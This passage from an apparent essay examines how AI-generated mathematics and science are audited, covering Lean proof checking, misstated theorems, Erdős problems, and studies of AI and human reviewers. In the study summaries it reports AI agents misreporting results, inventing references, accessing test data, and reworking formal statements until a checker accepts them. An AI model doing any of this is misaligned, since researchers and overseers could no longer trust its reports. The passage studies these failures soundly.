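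In a separate test, HERA had to look for superconductivity in a device that the expert already knew was a superconductor. In one session, HERA varied the electric field across the device up to 0.60 volts per nanometre, never saw the resistance fall to zero, and concluded that the device didn't superconduct. The superconducting region began just beyond that point. An auditor could have found the error by comparing the range HERA covered with the range it could have covered, but would first have had to realise that the comparison mattered. After the operator pointed out the unexplored range in one message, HERA found the superconductivity.

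## Computer-checked proofs and the statements they prove

Experts can disagree about whether scientific reasoning is sound, as HERA's two graders did. Mathematicians can avoid most such disagreements because a computer program can check a proof step by step. This makes mathematics the best case for an artifact audit. Once the program accepts a proof, any remaining problem concerns what the theorem states, what its terms mean, who deserves credit or whether the result matters.

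### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A core program called the kernel checks each proof against its statement. If the proof passes, it establishes the statement "without any need to read the proof itself", as *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) puts it.

An auditor still has to look for gaps in a computer-checked proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes how someone who lacks a proof can type "sorry" in its place and carry on. Authors can also add their own axioms. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and for the main results in *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026) it lists only the three standard ones.

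Computer checking catches errors that people miss. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, a sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

But a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. The blog gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Fermat meant positive numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and any attempt to prove it will fail.

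Suppose someone asks an AI system for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and writes the goal as "there are natural numbers a, b, c and n ≥ 3 with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ". This statement is true because a = b = c = 0 satisfies the equation. Lean would accept the proof and the list of axioms would show no problem, but a paper claiming that the proof refutes Fermat's Last Theorem would be wrong, because the theorem is about positive integers.

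A condition that nothing satisfies has a similar effect. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) warns that Lean will accept a theorem with such a condition. For example, "every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes. Lean's conventions can also hide that something doesn't exist. In Lean, the "smallest" member of an empty set of natural numbers is 0, so "the smallest even prime greater than 2 is less than 10" is also true.

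Sometimes the Lean code openly proves less than the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI never claimed otherwise. In *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), the Lean theorem assumes 16 or 17 published results, depending on the dimension, so its conclusion depends on those results being correct.

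A mathematician who knows Lean can usually spot a mismatch by reading the statement, but some statements depend on very long definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the Xena blog reports no known careful check of those for the exceptional groups on the list. It describes the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right, because if a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But a definition that let in too many groups would leave the theorem true, and perhaps easier to prove, so the proof can't rule out that mistake.

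### Answers to problems that Erdős didn't mean

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which a public website collects. In December 2025 Google DeepMind gave the 700 then listed as open to Aletheia, a research agent that uses its Gemini model. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes the results. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose instead of Lean, and its AI verifier picked out 212 as possibly correct. Mathematicians graded 200 of these and left 12 undecided, some because the question was too open-ended.

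| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but for a problem Erdős didn't intend | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

If every proof had been written in Lean, a checker would have rejected the flawed ones. It could also have settled a disagreement over problem 1051, where four mathematicians accepted a step that a fifth considered too loose. But it would have passed the 50 answers in the middle row, which make up about four fifths of the technically correct answers.

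In most of those 50, Aletheia misread a term. The website explains its conventions, but the researchers hadn't given them to Aletheia, which often chose another legitimate meaning. Supplying the conventions would probably have prevented many of these mistakes, so the four-fifths figure shouldn't be taken as typical of AI mathematics. Other problem statements lacked a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's papers.

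A harder version of problem 75 was missing one. The problem is about graphs, which are networks of points with some pairs joined. The question is whether a graph can need ℵ₁ colours (ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable number) to give joined points different colours, even though every finite set of its points contains at least some fixed fraction of points with no two joined.

Aletheia used pairs (x, y) as its points, with x before y in a very long ordered list, and joined each (x, y) to every (y, z). Any n of these pairs include at least n/4 with no two joined. To see why, suppose we toss a fair coin for each list element in the n pairs and keep (x, y) if x lands heads and y lands tails. No two kept pairs are joined, because keeping both (x, y) and (y, z) would require y to land both tails and heads. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of being kept, so the average number kept is n/4, and at least one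 outcome must keep that many.

The researchers had to assume an extra axiom, the continuum hypothesis, to repair Aletheia's argument about the colours. The repaired proof answers the question as written. But the proof makes this graph need ℵ₁ colours by using a list so long that the graph has more than ℵ₁ points, and the intended problem allows only ℵ₁ points. Erdős had left that limit out of a 1995 paper, and the website had copied the paper accurately. An auditor who compared the proof with its source would have found no discrepancy. The researchers learned of the omission from outside experts.

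The same difficulty arises when the proof is in Lean. The AI system Aristotle solved Erdős problem 728 in January 2026, but *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the website's wording of the problem was vague at the time and that Erdős's intention was unclear.

Even the 13 good answers were less impressive than they first looked. Five pointed to solutions already in the literature, four rediscovered published solutions, and four seemed to be new. The number that seemed new had fallen from nine as people found earlier work. Feng and colleagues thought that none of the four would make a research paper alone, and that some were at the level of student exercises.

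AI systems have since solved much more important problems. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes a result on Erdős's unit-distance conjecture as the first AI proof that would probably have been published in mathematics' top journal if people had done it alone. Mathematicians still have to judge whether a problem is important, but they can do this before a proof exists. Epoch AI, a research group, has published 68 conjectures in Lean, chosen so that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

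### Freezing the claim before the check

Statements can also change during translation into Lean. An AI system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it may end up with a different theorem. Eigner and colleagues mention a Lean proof about fluid flow in which an estimate used m + 5 derivatives where the text had m + 4. They also cite a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues that no algorithm can always determine whether a translation is faithful. That result concerns the worst case, and most statements are far easier to compare.

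Their framework tries to prevent such changes by freezing the list of claims before any tool runs. Each tool then gets its own formal version of a claim, written from the frozen words and never from another tool's code. The AI system translates each version literally back into a sentence, which a person can compare with the original. If a claim could be true on one reading and false on another, the software tests both readings.

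In October 2026 they tried it on the claim "The largest value of f(x) = x e^(−x) on [0, ∞) is 0.37." The slope of f is (1 − x)e^(−x), which is positive before x = 1 and negative after it, so the largest value is f(1) = 1/e, or 0.36788 to five decimal places.

| Reading of "0.37" | Wolfram Language | Lean | MATLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 37/100 | Refuted | Refuted | Inconclusive |
| Rounded, so at least 0.365 and below 0.375 | Proved | Proved | Inconclusive |

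MATLAB found the value 1/e but couldn't prove that the function never exceeds it. The author had to choose whether to keep the rounded figure or print 1/e.

The run covered only two short claims, and the AI system had proposed both. It also wrote the versions for all three tools, so it could have repeated the same misreading in each. A rule about rounded decimals already covered this ambiguity. Problem 75 would have been harder because its wording wasn't ambiguous, and freezing that wording would have preserved Erdős's omission.

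The framework also includes an audit that changes one condition at a time and repeats the check, but it was not tried in this run. The proof that Fermat was wrong would fail if a, b and c were required to be positive, but a person or program has to think of adding that requirement.

### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI's most closely examined proof establishes that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. OpenAI took the proof to a committee of five physicists, chaired by David Gross, who reported on their work in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026).

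In early November the committee was checking the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code against the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version against the informal one. It had little existing work to start from. *Calabi-Yau at 50* notes that Lean's physics library doesn't yet define a quantum field theory.

On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. An existence theorem is a claim that something meets a list of conditions, and if the list is too short, a different theory may meet them too. The committee wrote stronger tests and the submission passed. OpenAI had therefore proved what it announced, but nobody could have known this from Lean's acceptance of the original theorem alone.

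The committee also found that OpenAI's material didn't properly credit the earlier work the construction relies on. Lean can't detect this, because a proof is equally valid whoever had the idea. Logs help only a little. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning to make sure that it hadn't copied its four rediscovered solutions directly from the published ones, but they acknowledge that it could have absorbed the published solutions in training.

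All this took five prominent physicists several weeks for one result. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that OpenAI's 722 papers will overwhelm mathematicians' limited attention. In their view, people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising it, and a mass of unread proofs contributes little to that process. The committee's experience supports their point that getting the statement right is difficult. Their larger complaint, that proofs without understanding are of little use, concerns the value of these results rather than their truth.

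The committee had caused controversy by withholding OpenAI's material while it checked. It still favours a short delay so that a proof can be published with an explanation of what it does and does not establish. But until physicists have openly discussed such a policy, the committee is releasing everything it receives and marking unexamined items as unassessed.

### Where there is no proof checker

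An empirical study has the same gap between the claim and what someone checks, but it has no equivalent of Lean. Lean confirms that a theorem follows from the axioms, whereas rerunning an analysis checks only the calculation, and the conclusion still depends on assumptions about the world. The statistical software that Eigner and colleagues built therefore never reports a claim as proved, only as supported, not supported or inconclusive.

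A misstated theorem is also sometimes easier to notice than a bad measure. The faulty version of Fermat's theorem is impossible to prove, so failed attempts give mathematicians a reason to reread the statement. An experiment with a bad measure still produces a number, as the honesty study did, and nothing in the run prompts anyone to reconsider the definition.

Freezing the claims carries over better. The statistical software locks all the analysis code before it computes any results, which would have stopped the welfare agents from choosing a favourite among 100 specifications. It applies published default rules, such as a 5% significance threshold, and runs two versions if the plan doesn't name the type of test or its direction. But it doesn't run two versions when the wording of a claim is ambiguous. "Trading volume rose" was true of the fund in dollars but false in shares, and the software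 would test only one of these unless somebody noticed the ambiguity before the claims were final.

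## Tests of who finds conceptual errors

A reviewer has to notice when a claim is ambiguous or a measure is unsuitable, and researchers have tested how often human and AI reviewers find errors. To set a standard for what counts as an error, some researchers plant errors, some use errors that led to corrections of published papers, and others ask experts to judge each criticism. The choice matters a great deal, because AI reviewers find nearly every error in some tests and miss most of them in others.

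### Planted and mechanically checkable errors

Researchers can test a reviewer by planting errors, because they then know what the reviewer should find. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built an AI scientist system that records every action, and audit agents that search the record and answer a scientist's questions about it. When the researchers planted errors in these records, the audit agents found them with an F1 score of 96.5%.

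They also compared human reviewers with and without an audit agent. Reviewers with an agent reported findings that matched inserted errors at nine times the rate of reviewers who had only the paper and code. They also found 14 times as many valid errors overall. Ratios that large probably mean that the reviewers without an agent found very little. The audit agents also discovered that the system had gained access to test data while developing a model, an error that nobody had inserted.

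Suppose someone used the honesty study for such a test and changed 31% to 41% in one sentence of the paper. An auditor that found the altered number would get a perfect score without asking whether refusals measure honesty. The flawed measure was already in the paper, so it isn't on the answer key. An auditor that pointed it out would get no credit for doing so, and a strict scoring rule would count the finding as a false alarm.

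For *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), Dong read every flag that an AI auditor had raised on supposedly clean results and datasets. Some of the flags pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident.

One of Dong's experiments compared this auditor, a language model, with ordinary code that checks whether each number in a report matches its source. The code caught all 49 cases in which a report, its results file and its log disagreed, but none of the 25 in which all three contained the same wrong result. The language model flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21. A language model can therefore detect some false results even when the records agree. But these 25 errors weren't conceptual, since rerunning the research code would have exposed them.

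Another experiment tested something closer to conceptual error. Dong collected 110 short programs that passed the tests their author could see but failed hidden ones. In eight readings, the main auditor caught 30% of them and also flagged 16% of correct programs. Auditors from three model families all missed the same 57 faulty programs. Two language models later judged that the written instructions for 44 of those 57 hadn't settled what the program should do. One of the two had also run the experiments, so this judgment isn't independent. If it is right, comparing those 44 programs with their instructions could not have revealed the faults.

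In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 117 computer-science papers written by three AI agents. Two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files, focusing on integrity because "a reported number either matches results.json or it does not". They left novelty to AI reviewers because they considered it subjective.

| Agent | Papers whose results didn't match the files | Papers with invented references | Average score from the manuscript alone (0–10) |
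|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5% | 8% | 4.93 |
| Claude Code | 31% | 36% | 5.45 |
| Kimi Code | 77% | 72% | 4.24 |

An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average score close to that of human submissions to the ICLR conference (5.42), although almost a third of the papers contained results that didn't match Claude Code's files. This supports Luo and colleagues' finding that auditors do better with logs and code than with the paper alone. AI reviewers that could read the files scored all three agents 0.4 to 0.9 points lower, but they were different reviewers with different instructions, so access to the files may explain only part of the drop.

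Codex had by far the best record on integrity, but most of its experiments were too small, using a single small dataset and one model. Ranking the agents by integrity alone would have put Codex first and hidden this weakness. The inspectors recorded the weakness, so in practice they went beyond the checks they considered objective.

Planted errors can be conceptual as well as mechanical. In a 2008 study, 607 reviewers read reports of clinical trials that contained hidden errors of method, such as a flawed procedure for assigning patients at random. The reviewers found 27% of the errors. According to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, researchers extended this experiment to 15 language models in October 2026. The weakest model found 53% of the errors and the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%. The models' training data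 may have covered the 2008 study, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because Opus 5.5 reached 99% on newer papers.

Some of these errors are conceptual by the definition used here. A trial can follow its written plan exactly, with every number correct, and still assign patients in a way that favours one treatment. Finding the flaw takes knowledge of how trials should work, and the models either had more of that knowledge than most of the human reviewers or applied it more thoroughly. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* describes what may be the same experiment, in which nearly a quarter of reviewers found at most one of nine planted errors.

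However, faulty randomisation is a standard topic in courses on clinical trials, so a reviewer knows to look for it.

### Errors in published papers

Errors that researchers made by accident are a more realistic test. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from 2025, introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched any of the 91. Models rarely found the same errors again in repeated tests. Experts compared some of the models' mistakes to students' misunderstandings.

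The 6.1% figure is hard to interpret because a published paper may also contain errors that nobody has reported, and a model would have lost points for finding one.

In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts instead examined the errors reported by a checker built on GPT-5. The researchers told the checker to look for objective mistakes, such as factual errors and claims that contradict the paper's results. The experts confirmed 83.2% of the 316 reported mistakes they examined. Much of the improvement over SPOT may come from the newer model, but the scoring was also more generous, since a genuine error counted even if nobody had reported it before. The 83.2% figure doesn't show how many errors the checker missed. The researchers also excluded judgements about novelty and significance, so the test can't show whether the checker would recognise a pointless question.

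*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen mathematics papers. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that a proof described certain mathematical objects incorrectly. Castillo-Ramirez had wondered for some time whether that part was right. A mathematician can check a reported error by working through the proof, so false alarms are fairly easy to dismiss.

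### Criticisms that scientists judged one by one

Experts can judge flaws that aren't on any answer key. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) split human and AI reviews of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals into 2,960 criticisms. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating whether each criticism was correct, whether a correct one was significant, and whether it came with enough evidence.

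GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure that combined the three ratings, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as that reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but the scientists more often considered the AI reviewers' correct criticisms significant and well supported.

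The higher AI score doesn't mean that AI found more of what was wrong, because the AI reviews were shorter. The researchers told the AI reviewers to make at most five criticisms, and they averaged 4.2. Human reviews had no such limit and averaged 8.8 criticisms, which could include minor remarks that lowered the score. If 60% of the criticisms in an average AI review were good, it would contain about 2.5 good criticisms. At 48.2%, an average human review would contain about 4.2. This calculation is rough because the averages come from slightly different groups of reviewers.

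The AI reviewers could read the code that came with 74% of the papers. One of these papers presented a method for simulating the motion of molecules, which has to solve a set of equations many times. An AI reviewer noticed that the code for solving them had no protection against nearly identical training examples, which can make the solver fail. It tried a small example, and the solver crashed. The flaw mattered because the paper presented the method as something other scientists could run without supervision.

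A human reviewer of the same paper suggested comparing the new method with an established simulation method. The reviewer also asked whether the new method would work with a more accurate description of electrons, which could make it useful for a wider range of problems. Both comments came from knowing what chemists already use and need. Kim and colleagues chose these criticisms as illustrations, so the examples can't show how often each kind of reviewer raises each kind of point.

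An AI reviewer made about 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, and another human made 26%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms resembled nothing in the human reviews. On another measure, the overlap was 21% between two AI reviewers and 3% between two humans, so a second AI reviewer would add less than a second person.

Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. Most of the incorrect criticisms came from three of them: limited knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material in long papers and supplements, and exaggerating minor problems. The first is the most serious for conceptual review, because a reviewer who doesn't know which simplifications a field accepts can't tell a mistake from a convention.

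A more recent comparison favours AI more strongly. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts, chosen because editors and authors had judged those reviews unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure the researchers could construct. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors who didn't know which reviews were AI-written preferred the AI ones in a large majority of cases.

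King and Worthington cite two other recent comparisons, which had conflicting results. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than human ones on five of seven criteria. But for 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Comparing whole reviews is less informative than rating individual criticisms, because an editor may prefer a review for being thorough and clear even if neither review mentions the paper's worst flaw.

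### Criticism from running a study again

Reviewers rarely run the study they are reviewing. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) tested what an AI agent notices when it reruns the studies it reviews. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, received 111 published papers reporting material properties calculated with the physics software Quantum ESPRESSO. It read each paper, wrote a summary and a plan, ran the calculations and compared its results with the published ones. It reproduced 75.8% of 571 published values to within 5%.

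The agent raised substantive concerns about 47 of the papers (42%), although nobody had asked it to criticise them. Huang sorted the 88 concerns by when they first appeared.

| When the concern appeared | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| While reading | 3 | The energy that binds a gas molecule to a nanotube was over a thousand times too large |
| After a failed calculation | 22 | A semiconductor's band gap almost vanished under one standard description of its atoms and returned under another |
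| After a successful calculation | 49 | A gap between energy levels in tungsten disulphide was 571 millielectronvolts in the paper but 429 in the rerun |
| After a further cross-check | 14 | Two separate calculations gave vibration frequencies about half as high as the paper's |

Huang attributed 85 of the 88 concerns (96.6%) to something the agent had run, and concludes that criticism emerges from reproduction rather than reading. This count includes any concern that the agent suspected while reading and then confirmed with a calculation. When a language model reclassified the concerns without seeing the first classification, it labeled 25 of the 88 as already present in substance in the agent's reading notes. By that classification, 71.6% of the concerns needed a run.

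Even the lower figure may overstate the need for a run. The agent's task was to reproduce results, so it had little reason to write down criticisms as it read. The papers had also passed peer review, which had presumably removed some of the errors that a reader could see. Huang acknowledges this selection and that the order of events doesn't show what caused a criticism. Huang expects readers to find a larger share of the errors in unreviewed papers. The 88 concerns have also not been confirmed as errors.

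In the tungsten disulphide example, either reading the paper or rerunning the calculation could have revealed the error. Experiments had given 400 to 410 millielectronvolts, so a physicist who remembered that value could have questioned the 571 without calculating anything. But few reviewers compare every number in a paper with experiments, while an agent that reruns the calculation will almost certainly notice the difference.

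Huang then had agents examine one paper in depth. The paper, published in Nature Communications in 2016, predicted that transistors made from single layers of arsenic or antimony would meet industry targets at lengths below 10 nanometres. This time, the agent had to list its concerns about the physics before using any tools. It listed 14, including that the authors had assumed no electrical resistance where the metal contacts meet the material.

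Later calculations showed how much this assumption mattered. At a length of 5 nanometres, the transistor would lose its claimed advantage unless the resistance was below 31 ohm-micrometres, about a quarter of the lowest value that experiments with such materials had achieved. The journal's own reviewers had not raised this objection in any of their 21 comments.

The agent had raised the concern by reading the paper with some knowledge of physics, and the calculations turned it into a strong argument. In an earlier trial, when the agent read about its tools and the paper together, it listed only five concerns, mostly ones the tools could easily test. An auditor who starts with whatever is easy to run may therefore overlook more important conceptual problems.

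The calculations also weakened one of the agent's criticisms. The agent had objected that the paper probably used a method known to underestimate a material's band gap, the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, and predicted that a better method would show the transistor switching off more sharply. The objection to the method was correct, and the better method raised the band gap by 69%. But the transistor switched slightly less sharply and its current fell by only 4%, which made little difference to the paper's conclusion.

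The agent's final report contained a conceptual error of its own. The agent had fitted a straight line to three of the material's vibration frequencies and extended it to a negative value, which would normally suggest that the material is unstable. But such frequencies follow a curve, so the negative value came from the choice of fit. The calculation had run as intended, and a rerun would have given the same number. A human reviewer of Huang's paper noticed the mistake by reading the text.

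Auditors can also misread a rerun's results. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a case from a project to reproduce ICML 2026 papers. The organisers had claimed that a result in one paper was wrong, but withdrew the claim when they found that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. If one program reports 90 seconds and another reports 1.5 minutes, both records are correct, but someone who compares only the numbers will conclude that the first program is 60 times slower.

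Dong, Zhang and Zheng also used an AI agent to check 133 tables and figures in 36 papers at another conference. Of these checks, 85 were unsuccessful, but 68 of those did not justify a request to the authors. Private data or a very long experiment can prevent a full rerun even if nothing is wrong with the paper. Three of the 48 successful checks still led to requests for a clarification or repair. To interpret a run's outcome, the agent needed information from the authors about what their code was supposed to reproduce.

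### False alarms about astrophysics

In November 2026, a widely shared post on X claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped find 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, examined the claim with Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist. The post mentioned an audit of 50,000 papers, but most were only screened for problems such as plagiarism and chatbot text, and the screen found very little. The 872 supposed errors came from a detailed check of 659 papers, an average of more than one per paper.

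The first error on the list was in a paper on how the amount of heavy elements in a galaxy relates to its mass, which reported that its simulations matched observations. Astronomers can't measure these elements directly, so they estimate them from the galaxy's light with one of several formulas, called calibrations. The AI objected that the match depended on mixing calibrations for galaxies from different periods of cosmic history.

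Torrey considered the word "match" generous but supported by the evidence, and therefore not an error. The AI's correction also relied too much on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because each one is uncertain. Torrey had no obvious motive to defend the paper, having co-written one of the studies that criticise its claim.

The AI was right that the choice of calibration affects the comparison, but it misjudged how much weight astronomers give to any one calibration. AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study often lacked this kind of subfield knowledge. Torrey could settle the matter quickly because of years of work on the subject.

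Durrett writes that many of the 872 reported errors are mistakes by the AI, but Torrey looked at only a few, all from papers that were already familiar. That is enough to discredit the headline number, but not to estimate how many of the other errors are real. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study needed just under ten minutes per criticism on average. At that pace, experts would need about 140 hours to check all 872.

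### Is conceptual review reliable enough?

Conceptual review isn't reliable enough to be "the standard" if that means treating a study as sound because reviewers approved it. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had separate committees review the same submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Some of this disagreement concerns taste, but people also miss plain flaws. The clinical-trial reviewers missed almost three quarters of the planted errors. The experts who passed most of the AI analyses of immigration and other questions approved work with opposite conclusions.

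Disagreement about what to criticise is less worrying, because two reviewers may mention different flaws in the same paper and both be right. This is a reason to have several reviewers with different knowledge. Other people can also check a specific objection, whereas contradictory verdicts on a whole paper are hard to resolve. Calculations confirmed that the contact resistance mattered, an astrophysicist explained why the calibrations weren't an error, and someone could test the honesty score by telling a model to feign ignorance. A journal could therefore require authors to answer each serious objection instead of relying on how many reviewers liked the paper.

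This standard would still depend on somebody raising the objection, and these tests provide little evidence of how often people do so when a conceptual error is unfamiliar. The clinical-trial experiments come closest, but their errors were of known types. A better test could use studies like Eulig's, in which the results held up but the explanations were known to be wrong. Some reviewers would receive only the paper, some only the code and logs, and some both. Each group should also review studies with correct explanations, since otherwise a reviewer who objects to everything would get a perfect score.
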